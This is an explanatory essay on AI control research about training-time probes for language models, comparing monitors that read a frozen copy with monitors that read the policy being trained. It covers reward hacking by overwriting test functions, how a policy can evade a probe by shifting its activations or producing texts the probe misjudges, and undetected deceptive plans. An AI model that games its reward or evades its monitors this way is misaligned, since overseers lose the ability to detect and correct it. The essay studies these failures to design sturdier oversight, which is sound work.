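# Should training-time monitors read frozen components or the parameters being trained?

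## What a training-time monitor reads, and which parts can be frozen

A training-time monitor scores a machine-learning model during training. Developers use them on large language models to catch unwanted behaviour, such as cheating on a test or inventing facts, while the model is still learning it. Some monitors read the text the model writes, while others read the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Developers may only log the score for people to inspect, or they may use it in training to push the model away from whatever the monitor detects.

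When a monitor reads a model's internals and its score is fed back into training, training can change what the monitor reads. The model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating while its internals shift until the monitor no longer detects it. One proposed safeguard is to let the monitor read only a network that training cannot alter. Judging this proposal requires knowing which parts of the setup change during training and which stay fixed.

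### Policy, activations and probe

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An optimizer trains it by gradient descent, which means calculating how a small change in each weight would change the loss, a measure of error, and moving every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself. A reward function scores them, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make high-reward answers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

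The network splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, often several thousand numbers long, called an activation. An activation depends on both the text and the weights used to compute it, so a change in either can change the activation.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from activations. The simplest kind is linear. For an activation $h$ it computes

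$$s = w^{\top} h + b,$$

where $w$ is a list of learned numbers, one for each entry of $h$, and $b$ is a constant. A score above zero means that the probe detects the concept. To build a probe for harmfulness, Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, took 750 harmful and 750 benign answers, ran them through a model, and fitted $w$ and $b$ to separate the two sets of activations. Other probes have more parts, for instance an attention mechanism that weighs some tokens more heavily than others, but they remain tiny beside the network they read.

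Probes work because networks often represent a concept internally even when their output does not reliably express it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this in *Features as Rewards* to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized open model, to predict the grades that a stronger model with web search had given to a large number of claims. The probes then supplied rewards far more cheaply than the grader could.

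The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones.

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks examples, regardless of where the cutoff between "yes" and "no" lies. This matters when the model has changed since the probe was fitted. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses a probe fitted before training to distinguish problems whose answer the model can derive from those whose answer it cannot, and scores above zero count as "derivable". In ten runs after reinforcement learning, mean scores were +2 to +13 on underivable problems and +22 to +27 on derivable ones, so the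 original cutoff would classify a typical problem of either kind as derivable. The AUROC was still 0.92 to 0.99 because the ranking had survived. A probe can therefore fail as an alarm with a fixed threshold and still contain nearly all the information that a recalibrated alarm would need.

### One step of training with a monitor

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe a typical case in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole. The model could redefine the function that runs the tests and so pass without solving the problem. Exploiting a loophole like this is called reward hacking. At each training step, the model wrote sixteen answers to each of sixteen problems. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer with the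 others written for the same problem.

An invented example shows how a probe affects such a step. Suppose the policy writes four answers to one problem. One solves it, one overwrites the tests, and two fail. The task reward is 1 for each of the two answers that pass and 0 for the others. A probe for cheating gives 0.9 to the answer that overwrites the tests and 0.1 to the rest, and the trainer subtracts the probe score from the task reward. The honest solution now has a reward of 0.9, the cheating one 0.1, and the failures −0.1 each, so the group's mean is 0.2. GRPO makes answers above the mean more probable and answers below it less probable (it also divides by the group's spread, which does not affect the signs). The honest solution is 0.7 above the mean and the cheating one is 0.1 below. Without the probe, both would have been 0.5 above the mean, and the update would have reinforced them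 equally.

The score can also be turned into a yes-or-no signal with a threshold. Wong and colleagues chose a threshold that 5% of clean validation examples would trip, then either penalized the flagged answer or dropped it from the update. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) wanted to discourage reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer. They gave no reward and no weight in the update to any answer whose average probe score reached a threshold.

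In all of these schemes, a network called the reader model processes the finished answer, and the probe scores the resulting activations. The reader can be live, meaning it is the policy itself and its weights change at every step, or frozen, in which case it is usually a copy of the policy saved before training. Parekh and Goyal used a frozen copy with the policy's initial weights. The policy writes an answer, the copy processes that text token by token without writing anything of its own, and the probe scores the copy's activations. The optimizer then updates only the policy.

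### How a probe penalty changes the weights

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, wrote the effect of a probe penalty as a sum of two terms, which makes the role of the reader model explicit. The penalty itself is an average cost:

$$\omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} \rho(s_t)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is all the policy's weights. The policy receives a prompt $x$ and writes an answer $\tau$ of $T$ tokens. At token $t$ the probe gives the score $s_t$, which the function $\rho$ converts into a nonnegative cost. The discount $\gamma \in (0, 1]$ makes later tokens count for less when it is below 1. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is over prompts and the answers the policy might write.

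To reduce this cost, the optimizer needs its gradient, the list of its rates of change with respect to each weight. With the policy as its own reader, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\omega = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\rho(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\rho'(s_t)\,\nabla_\theta s_t\right].$$

The sum on the left is the policy-gradient term, and it changes which texts the policy writes. Here $\pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes the answer $\tau$ when given the prompt $x$, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau \mid x)$ is the direction of weight change that makes that answer more probable. The cost multiplies this direction, and the optimizer moves against the gradient, so high-cost answers become rarer. The probe score enters this term only as a number, so a number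 from a human grader would work in the same way.

The sum on the right acts on the score of a text that has already been written. Its factor $\nabla_\theta s_t$ gives the rate at which the score of that fixed text changes with the weights, and $\rho'(s_t)$ is the slope of the cost function at the current score. For a linear probe, moving against this term pushes the activation opposite to $w$. This can lower the cost even if every answer stays the same, word for word. It may also change behaviour, since later layers compute the next token from the same activations, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

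The split is a case of a more general result. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman et al., 2015) shows that when weights affect a loss through both random sampling and differentiable computation, the gradient has a term for each route.

The score is attached if the trainer keeps both terms, so that gradients flow back through the probe into the activations, and detached if the trainer keeps only the policy-gradient term. This choice does not arise in the same form with a frozen reader, because the score of a fixed text does not depend on $\theta$ and the right-hand term is therefore zero.

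As Fel and colleagues put it, "detachment does not freeze the reader". Detaching the score from a live reader only makes the optimizer ignore how that score depends on the policy's weights when it computes a step. Each step still changes the weights for other reasons, which changes the activations and can therefore change the score of a fixed text.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, measured this side effect. They trained an image generator on scores it gave its own images, with no gradient passing through the score. Before training, they set aside matched pairs of good and bad images, which the judge ranked repeatedly during training. When the judge shared its trainable weights with the generator, its AUROC on these pairs fell to 0.630. When the judge used the original weights, its AUROC stayed at exactly 0.812. The judge was the model's tendency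 to answer "yes" to a question about the image, which is not a probe in the sense used here, and the result doesn't show how large the effect would be in a language model. The experiment does isolate the cause, because the two conditions trained the same parts of the generator and differed only in which weights the judge used.

The drift can occur even when the probe plays no part in training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a probe that only measured a language model during GRPO on a coding reward. The performance of the original probe, fitted on the base model, fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted on each checkpoint's activations fell to 0.792. About half of the loss therefore came from the original probe no longer matching the model, and refitting did not recover the rest.

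Wong and colleagues named the two ways a policy can come to escape a probe. In semantic evasion, the policy writes texts that the probe would have misjudged from the start. In representation evasion, the policy's activations shift so that the probe misjudges texts it would once have caught. They tracked this shift by running the same answers through both the trained model and the base model and taking the difference between the two probe scores. A frozen reader rules out representation evasion because its activations for a given text never change, but it doesn't rule out semantic evasion.

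### What "frozen" can mean

Papers on this subject use the word "frozen" for several design choices that are independent of one another, or nearly so.

"Frozen" most often refers to the probe's own weights, $w$ and $b$. Almost every method holds these fixed while the optimizer updates the policy, because otherwise the optimizer could lower the penalty by making the probe less accurate. Methods differ in whether they refit the probe between updates. Libon and colleagues' frozen regime uses the first probe for the whole run. In their continuously updated regime, the probe stays fixed during each policy update and then trains for a few steps on the new activations. They also tried fitting a new probe from scratch after every update. A probe can also be refitted after training, only to check whether the concept is still readable. Fel and colleagues rank such checks by how much of the original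 monitor they allow to change: the same probe unchanged, then a new linear probe, a nonlinear probe, a probe on another layer, and finally a different model.

Whether to freeze the probe, whether to freeze the reader model, and whether to let gradients pass through the score are separate choices. A probe with fixed weights can read activations that change at every step. Libon and colleagues found that probes in their frozen regime are easy to exploit, but in that regime only the probe, the smallest component, is frozen. The reader is still being trained, and gradients pass through the score. Their result is therefore not evidence against frozen readers, which they did not test.

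| Arrangement | Reader model | Gradient through the score | Probe during training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe loss, fixed probe | Live | Yes | Fixed | Libon and colleagues, "frozen" regime |
| Probe loss, updated probe | Live | Yes | Refitted after each policy update | Libon and colleagues, "continuously updated" regime |
| Reward penalty, fixed probe | Live | No | Fixed | Wong and colleagues |
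| Reward, updated probe | Live | No | Refitted after each policy update | Fel and colleagues, one of several variants |
| Reward or filter from a frozen copy | Frozen | No | Fixed | Prasad and colleagues; Parekh and Goyal |
| Measurement only | Live | Score not used in training | Fixed or refitted | *Decodable In-Context State*; *Honesty Is a Race* |

Specialists also confuse these arrangements. Parekh and Goyal say their method differs from that of Prasad and colleagues because theirs reads a frozen base, "not the changing policy". But Prasad and colleagues state that their reward probes also ran on the base model's activations during training. They moved the probes to the trained policy only when using them after training, to avoid keeping two models in memory.

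### Frozen weights under a trainable adapter

Many of these experiments do not train all of the policy's weights, which adds another sense of "frozen". Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheap way to train large models called low-rank adaptation. A layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$. LoRA leaves $W_0$ as it is and adds a correction:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

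If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The optimizer changes only $A$ and $B$, which together form the adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, it trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted network at first computes exactly what the original did. In practice, the correction is also multiplied by a constant $\alpha/r$ that sets its strength.

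In such a run, more than 99% of the weights may be frozen, but the policy is still a live reader. The output $h$ contains the term $BAx$, which changes with every update, and later layers take $h$ as their input. The optimizer can therefore change any activation that a probe reads downstream of an adapter. An adapter placed entirely above the probe's layer would not change the probe's reading of a given text. Libon and colleagues trained their policy with adapters and kept them active when reading it.

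The same construction also provides a frozen reader with little extra memory, because switching off the adapter leaves $W_0$, the original network. Chen and Pan's shared judge used the base weights plus the adapter, while their frozen judge used the base weights alone. The policy kept its adapter in both conditions.

### The principle and three views on it

The principle under test is that a training-time monitor should read activations from a reader model whose weights the optimizer cannot change. Freezing the probe's weights, detaching the score, or freezing the base model beneath active adapters does not satisfy this principle.

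Prasad and colleagues, like Parekh and Goyal, follow the principle and read a frozen copy, so the policy can improve its score only by writing different text. Libon and colleagues read the model being trained because they think a probe refitted as the policy changes can shape what the policy represents as well as what it writes. A third position, which they attribute to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, is that developers should never train on interpretability signals, whichever weights those signals come from.

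## The case for reading a frozen copy

Developers who put a monitor's score into the reward want a better score to mean better behaviour. A monitor that reads a frozen copy gives the same answer the same score throughout training, so any improvement in the score has to come from a change in the text.

Supporters also argue that a frozen reader gives the optimizer less information. With an attached score, the gradient gives the direction in which to change each number the probe reads. With a frozen reader, the optimizer receives only one number per answer and has to find out by trial and error which texts score well. Thomas McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, made this point in an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Don't Fight Backprop*. On this view, fooling a good probe through text alone can be harder than learning the behaviour it rewards. This may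 not hold for every probe and task, but a frozen copy is guaranteed to give the same reading for the same text.

### How activations can change while outputs stay the same

Suppose one layer of a small network computes two numbers for each text. The first, $h_1$, measures how harmful the text is, and the second, $h_2$, measures how formal it is. The next layer computes the output $y = 2h_1 + 3h_2$. A probe for harmfulness reads $h_1$ and gives the score $s = h_1 - 2$, where a score above zero counts as harmful. One harmful text has the activation $(5, 1)$, so the output is 13 and the score is 3.

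We can swap the two coordinates by exchanging the weights that produce $h_1$ with those that produce $h_2$. If we also exchange the 2 and the 3 in the next layer, the output stays the same for every text. But the probe still reads the first coordinate, which now holds formality.

| Network that the probe reads | Activation | Output | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before the swap | (5, 1) | 2·5 + 3·1 = 13 | 3 (harmful) |
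| Policy after the swap | (1, 5) | 3·1 + 2·5 = 13 | −1 (harmless) |
| Frozen copy, at any time | (5, 1) | 2·5 + 3·1 = 13 | 3 (harmful) |

*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) gives the general rule. Take a network $f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$, where the function $\sigma$ acts on each hidden number separately, and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders those numbers. Replace $W_1$ with $PW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^{\top}$. Reordering before or after $\sigma$ makes no difference, so

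$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

*Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) points out that in deeper networks of this kind, every hidden layer can have its own reordering while the input and final output stay the same.

A swap is a single jump, while gradient descent moves in small steps, but small steps can also change the probe score without changing the output. If $\sigma$ is the common ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, a hidden number can shrink while its outgoing weight grows to compensate. In the example, $h_1$ could fall smoothly from 5 to 1 as its outgoing weight rises from 2 to 10. The output would stay at 13 throughout, while the probe score would fall from 3 to −1.

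Large language models allow similar changes. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) cites two compression methods, QuaRot and SpinQuant, that rotate a model's residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. Both absorb the rotation into the neighbouring weights, so the full-precision model still computes the same function. A probe fitted before the rotation would point in the wrong direction afterwards, although a refitted probe could recover all the same information.

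These constructions prove that a model's activations can change while its outputs stay the same, but whether training changes them this way depends on the gradient. An attached score gives training a direct gradient toward lower $h_1$, since lowering $h_1$ lowers the penalty. This happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, where Libon and colleagues took a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed and trained it against a fixed linear probe. Within five steps, the activations of harmful and benign answers had shifted together until the harmful ones lay on the safe side of the probe's boundary. The two groups were still easy to tell apart, but the original cutoff no longer separated them.

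Detaching a live reader's score stops its gradient from changing the activations, though other updates may still change them. A frozen reader is unaffected in both cases, which is why the frozen judge in Chen and Pan's experiment held steady while the shared one declined.

### How RLFR trains against frozen probes

The best-known language-model test of this arrangement is RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), which Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire introduced in February 2026. They designed it to make Gemma-3-12B-IT, a chat model, invent fewer facts and correct any it does invent.

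The team built training data for the probes. Gemma wrote long, fact-heavy answers to about 21,000 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, extracted nearly five million checkable claims and looked each one up on the web twice. The team kept a verdict only when both checks agreed. About 65% of the claims had support, 23% did not, and the rest were undecided. Gemma then had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Untrained Gemma maintained 39% of the false claims, and only 15% of its corrections succeeded.

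The team used these labels to train four probes on the activations of the original Gemma. One locates claims in a text, another estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two predict Gemini's grade for a correction or a retraction. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data, and the other three had 0.88.

Each round of reinforcement learning then went as follows:

1. The policy wrote answers to a batch of prompts.
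2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processed those answers. Using its activations, the first two probes located claims and picked out those with at least a 0.7 estimated probability of being false.
3. For each selected claim, the policy wrote 32 interventions, which are short continuations that maintain, correct or retract the claim.
4. The frozen copy, prompted to act as a judge, checked the interventions for readability and specificity. Unreadable ones earned −0.2. Vague ones, and those that maintained the claim, earned 0.
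5. The frozen copy processed the remaining interventions, and the correction or retraction probe scored the resulting activations. This score became the reward, with a lower ceiling for retractions (0.65 against 0.95) because they are easier to write.
6. The optimizer made the better-scoring interventions more probable.

Each optimizer step used 32,768 interventions, and the run lasted 360 steps. The trainer also applied a KL penalty, a standard term that discourages the policy's next-token probabilities from moving away from those of a reference model, which helps keep the text natural. The team replaced the reference with the current policy every 192 steps, so the policy could drift further than a fixed reference would have allowed.

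### What RLFR achieved

On 999 test prompts, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts. The trained policy made fewer false claims on its own, which accounts for 10 percentage points. Inserting interventions into an answer while the policy was still writing it made its later claims more reliable, which accounts for another 35. The last 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves, after subtracting the harm done where they replaced true claims.

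Much of this reduction did not require training against a probe. With the same monitoring and inserted interventions, the original Gemma already hallucinated about 31% less. The effect of training is easier to see in how well individual interventions worked. On average over three seeds, the model successfully corrected 17% of the false claims that the probes caught, up from 4%, and properly retracted 36%, up from 13%.

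Gemini graded these outcomes with web search, so they are fairly good evidence against evasion. If the policy had only learned to evade the probes, the probe scores would have risen without a matching rise in Gemini's grades. The check is not fully independent, because the probes were trained to imitate Gemini and the evaluation reused the same prompts and tools. An error that Gemini makes consistently could affect both the probe scores and the grades. The team also checked more than 500 examples by hand.

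Side effects were small on most measures. Nine of ten benchmark scores moved by one point or less, and the tenth, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The policy's ordinary answers contained 63.4 claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not become evasive. But when the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the trained policy almost never maintained it, while the original model did so 37% of the time. This happened because the reward rules gave no reward for maintaining a claim.

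The probes also saved money. Computing the reward for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches alone would have cost $344,064. This saving favors probes over search-equipped graders but does not support freezing, because a probe on the policy's own activations would have saved at least as much.

Finally, the team tested whether the reward probes still worked on the model they had helped to train. The trained policy wrote 32 interventions for each flagged claim, a majority vote chose between correcting and retracting, and a probe picked the best candidate of the winning type. When the probe read the policy's activations, the policy corrected 22.9% of the detected false claims and properly retracted 32.4%. When it read the frozen copy's activations, the figures were 22.7% and 32.7%. The probes seem to rank interventions equally well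 on either model. But choosing among 32 candidates raised the combined success rate only from 52% to 55%, so a probe that had lost some accuracy might have produced nearly the same result.

### Whether freezing was the reason

Prasad and colleagues conclude that reading frozen weights, together with constraints that keep the text natural, was an effective safeguard against evasion. Their results support only the narrower claim that the combination worked. They report no training run that scored interventions on the policy's own activations, so their results don't show what would have happened without the frozen copy.

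That comparison matters because a frozen reader both keeps the activations of a given text constant and removes the gradient through the score. McGrath, a co-author, described these in the interview as "two lines of defense". A live reader with a detached score would only remove the gradient. If it had performed equally well, the benefit would have come from removing the gradient. Fel and colleagues later made such comparisons on other tasks. The KL penalty and the text judge may also have helped, since both discourage the strange texts that could fool a probe.

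Prasad and colleagues write in their summary of the work for Goodfire that changing behaviour was "far easier than changing representations". RLFR could not test this claim because it used a frozen reader, so the policy could gain no reward from changing its representations unless its text changed too.

The RLFR probes still worked on the trained policy, but that does not prove that the frozen reader preserved them either. The original probes in *Honesty Is a Race* kept a high AUROC without a frozen reader, even in six runs on harder problems (0.895 to 0.953). The probe in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* declined even though training never used its score and so put no pressure on it. The RLFR policy also stayed close to the original model, with an average KL divergence of less than 0.02 per token on the claims the team compared, and so small a change may be enough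 to explain why the probes still worked.

Freezing could not have guaranteed this result either. A policy trained against a frozen copy could swap its coordinates, as in the two-number example, and earn the same reward. The frozen monitor would still work, but anyone who later moved the probe to the policy would get wrong readings. The guarantee covers only the score used in training, not a monitor that reads the finished model.

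RLFR was also a favourable case because nothing else in the reward encouraged the policy to invent facts, but in Wong and colleagues' coding experiments the task reward itself encouraged cheating. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said in the interview that such a conflict could arise, for instance, if training also rewarded answers that please the user. McGrath agreed that this would be a good experiment, since human raters like confident answers and cannot always check them.

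Freezing a monitor preserves any mistakes already in its scores, so its accuracy matters as well. In an earlier version of their project, Prasad and colleagues rewarded the policy with grades that Gemma wrote out in text. The policy came to hallucinate more, which they attribute to Gemma being poor at telling good interventions from bad ones.

### Byrnes's argument about open loops

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, reached a similar principle by a different route. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, an essay from early 2026, he expects, as critics do, that training a language model directly against readings of its own internals will almost certainly go badly. But he thinks the human brain does something similar and avoids the most obvious failure.

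Byrnes uses compassion as an example. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away. He infers that the brain's reward system responds to particular activity inside a person's learned model of the world. In his simplified account, beliefs and desires occupy different parts of the brain, and beliefs are trained by predicting what happens next, while desires are trained by reward. The reward system reads the beliefs, but reward does not directly change them.

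The argument does not depend on the kind of monitor. Byrnes considers a linear probe, and even a team of researchers who pause the model after every computation and spend a week examining its activations. In both cases, he asks whether training on the result will push the model to undermine the monitor's reading.

A frozen copy meets Byrnes's condition more strictly than the brain does, because its weights never change, whereas a person's beliefs change with learning. The comparison is imperfect because the brain's reward system reads the beliefs that guide the person's own actions. A frozen copy is a separate network that processes the policy's text after it is written. Byrnes also stresses that language models do not keep beliefs and desires in separate places. A commenter on the essay suggested creating this separation with gradient routing, which confines certain updates to chosen weights,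 but conceded that suitable weights may not exist.

On 13 February 2026, Byrnes corrected his earlier claim that the system creates no gradient that directly undermines its own faithfulness, calling it oversimplified. Suppose a probe for deception feeds into the reward, and the model already has two deceptive plans, one that triggers the probe and one that does not. Nothing trains the beliefs to invent the second plan, but if the model happens to follow it, the reward will reinforce it. A plan that only partly avoids detection could also earn a partial reward and lead the model towards full evasion in small steps.

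Such accidents need not be rare. If a policy produced an undetected deception once in every thousand answers, a batch of 256 answers would contain at least one about 23% of the time, and ten such batches would contain at least one about 92% of the time. A frozen reader does not prevent this kind of semantic evasion. Byrnes still considers his arrangement much less obviously doomed than the usual one, because reward cannot directly reshape the beliefs to create an evasive plan. But he does not present it as a solution, and he argues that social instincts in people can also fail when someone learns to avoid the thoughts that would trigger them.

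### McGrath's advice not to fight gradient descent

McGrath treats reading a frozen copy as one case of a wider approach he calls intentional design. His Goodfire essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, proposes using interpretability to see what a model is about to learn from each example and to choose which lessons it should keep. In his example, training a model on arithmetic solutions written in pirate slang makes it better at arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate.

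To separate the two lessons, McGrath uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that researchers can label. He compares each feature's direction with the gradient at that layer, weights the result by how active the feature is, and averages over the text. This gives a rough list of what the update would strengthen. McGrath reports that deleting the pirate component from the gradient doesn't stop the model from learning pirate talk, because the data still reward it and other components of the model can produce it.

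He therefore advises developers to change what training rewards instead of fighting gradient descent by blocking one path to a reward that is still available. In the interview he gave the example of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting loopholes is allowed. A model that then exploits one is not disobeying, so the update is less likely to teach it to disregard instructions in general.

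McGrath considers backpropagating through a probe the plainest way to break this rule, because the model can satisfy the probe by shifting its activations away from what the probe detects. If the probe reads a frozen copy, the model can't do this, and producing better text is one of the few ways left to earn more reward. The rule is hard to apply in advance, though, because an attached score also changes what training rewards, and it fails only when shifting the activations is easier than changing the behaviour. Developers may have to run the experiment to find out which is easier.

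McGrath makes modest claims for the method. He said in the interview that Goodfire never saw the policy subvert the probe, but that further training made the policy incoherent, and the team stopped there. He would not yet use such techniques to train a frontier model, because they might damage the internal readings that other developers plan to use for a final safety check. His essay suggests using tools that take little compute for training and slower, more thorough ones for testing. Balsam advised against using the current methods to make a model less deceptive. He recommended using them on problems like hallucination, where developers can measure the outcome carefully and a failure would do limited harm.

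## The case for reading the model being trained

The objection to a frozen copy starts from the property that recommends it. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the policy's answer and $\theta_0$ for the weights that the copy keeps from before training. The copy turns the text into an activation $f_{\theta_0}(x, y)$, and the probe $g$ turns the activation into a score:

$$s = g\big(f_{\theta_0}(x, y)\big).$$

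The policy's current weights affect a frozen reader's score only through the answer the policy writes. If two policies write the same answer to the same prompt, one by solving the problem and the other by a method its developers would reject, both get the same score. A frozen reader is therefore a text classifier. It may detect things in a text that people miss, but it cannot show how the policy produced that text.

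For some purposes, a frozen model that reads the output is enough. Fel and colleagues distinguish between the concepts a model expresses and the concepts it relies on. A model expresses harmfulness if its output contains harmful content, and another model that sees the output can usually measure that. Invented facts also appear in the text, which helps explain why RLFR could work with a frozen copy of Gemma. Reliance is harder to observe from outside because it concerns what a decision depends on.

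### Reliance is a property of the computation

Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. An outside reader can detect that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the model's rating depends on it.

For example, suppose the screener's activation has two entries: $h_1$, which measures experience, and $h_2$, which is 1 for men and 0 for women. One screener computes the rating $2h_1$, and another computes $1.5h_1 + 2h_2$. Both give a man with $h_1 = 4$ a rating of 8, so no one could tell from his résumé and rating which screener he faced. A woman with the same experience would get 8 from the first screener and 6 from the second.

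To penalize reliance, Fel and colleagues measure how quickly the output changes along the direction of the unwanted concept. In its simplest form, the penalty is

$$\omega(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(v^{\top}\nabla_h\, r_\theta(h)\big)^2\right],$$

where $r_\theta$ is the part of the network that turns the activation $h$ into a rating, and $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. In the example $v$ is $(0, 1)$, so the first screener has a penalty of 0 and the second a penalty of 4. Other versions multiply the rate of change by the amount of the concept present in $h$, or replace the applicant's gender entry with another applicant's and measure the effect on the rating.

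A developer can also check whether gender affects the screener's ratings by sending it pairs of résumés that differ only in gender and comparing the results. This test needs the current policy but none of its activations. Fel and colleagues therefore overstate the need for internal access when they write that only the model's own computation can settle the question, though they are right about a single résumé and rating. Unlike the test, their penalty provides a gradient on every training example, even when the training data contain no such pairs.

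They tested this on bird images with the vision model DINOv2. In all 2,066 training images, waterbirds appeared on water and landbirds on land, so a model could get every label right from the background alone. To find the background's direction, the team compared activations for 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Ordinary training reached 51.6% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, while training with the reliance penalties reached 93% to 97.7%, averaged over three seeds.

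These figures come from runs in which the whole network was trainable. The penalties also worked when the team froze the encoder, the part that computes the activations, and trained only the readout above it. Measuring reliance therefore requires access to the changing weights that use the activations, though the activations themselves can come from frozen weights. A separate frozen copy of the policy does not contain those changing weights.

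With a trainable encoder, the concept's direction $v$ also needed updating during training. When $v$ stayed fixed, the encoder began to represent the background in a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. Recomputing $v$ every 50 steps let the penalty follow the change, and accuracy on the worst combination rose from about 85% to 95%.

### Sycophancy that the training text did not reveal

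The best evidence from language models for the reliance argument comes from an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Fel and colleagues trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of prepared answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Because the texts do not change during training, a frozen reader gives each one the same score at every step. Developers can use those scores to filter or relabel the data, but the scores contain no information about what the policy is learning from it.

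To measure sycophancy, the team asked the model factual multiple-choice questions, told it that its answer was wrong, and counted how often it changed the answer. Other researchers had already found that the DPO stage made OLMo 3 much more sycophantic. They suspected the preference pairs, most of which used Qwen3-32B to write the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected one. The larger model is more than ten times as sycophantic, and OLMo 3 may learn this difference even if no single answer shows it.

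A text judge found almost nothing to remove, labelling fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected answers than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs picked out by a sycophancy probe reduced the behaviour only slightly. A reliance penalty on the policy's preference between the two answers worked much better, keeping sycophancy close to its level before DPO while preserving nearly all of the improvement on other benchmarks. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

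The reliance penalty succeeded when it multiplied the rate of change by the amount of the concept, but not when it swapped the concept between examples or added noise to it. Adding the sycophancy direction to the policy's activations during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to learn it, also had moderate success.

The team measured sycophancy in conversation, where it was still visible. A developer could have had the policy answer challenges during training and used a frozen copy to score the replies. The comparison did not test whether this would have been enough, because all its methods worked with the prepared preference data. Its results do show that a monitor that reads only the training texts can miss a trait the policy is acquiring from them.

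### Refitting the probe as the policy changes

Monitoring the model being trained requires a probe that still works as the model's activations change. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which describes experiments by Libon and colleagues, compares a fixed probe with one that continues training as the policy changes and one fitted from scratch at every step. The policies were chat models that had lost the ability to refuse harmful requests or never had it, and a KL penalty kept them close to the original models.

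The fixed probe soon stopped working as the activations shifted, and the policies trained with it remained largely harmful. Training with either kind of updated probe substantially reduced harmful compliance and modestly reduced usefulness. The resulting models also did much better than the starting model on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful compliance, both on direct requests and under GCG, an automated attack that adds an optimized string of text to the prompt.

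A one-dimensional example shows why updating helps. Suppose harmful answers have activations near 5, benign answers have activations near 1, and the probe's boundary is at 3. If training subtracts 3 from every activation, the harmful answers move to 2 and the benign ones to −2. The fixed probe now classifies everything as benign, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A refitted probe would put its boundary at 0 and detect the harmful answers again, so shifting all the activations together can evade detection only until the next update.

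Even if a probe's weights are fixed, the activations it reads change as the model trains, so developers can either run the probe on a frozen copy of the model or keep updating the probe to match. Libon and colleagues showed that updating the probe can work, but Fel and colleagues later tried a frozen copy in the same setting and got less harmful models at the same level of usefulness.

The trained models seldom refused outright. They answered harmful requests as if they meant something innocent, or changed the subject to something harmless and unrelated in a flattering tone. Such answers do less harm, but a user may not realize the model avoided the question. A newly fitted linear probe could still separate harmful from benign activations at every layer, so the training had not hidden harmfulness from monitors refitted afterward.

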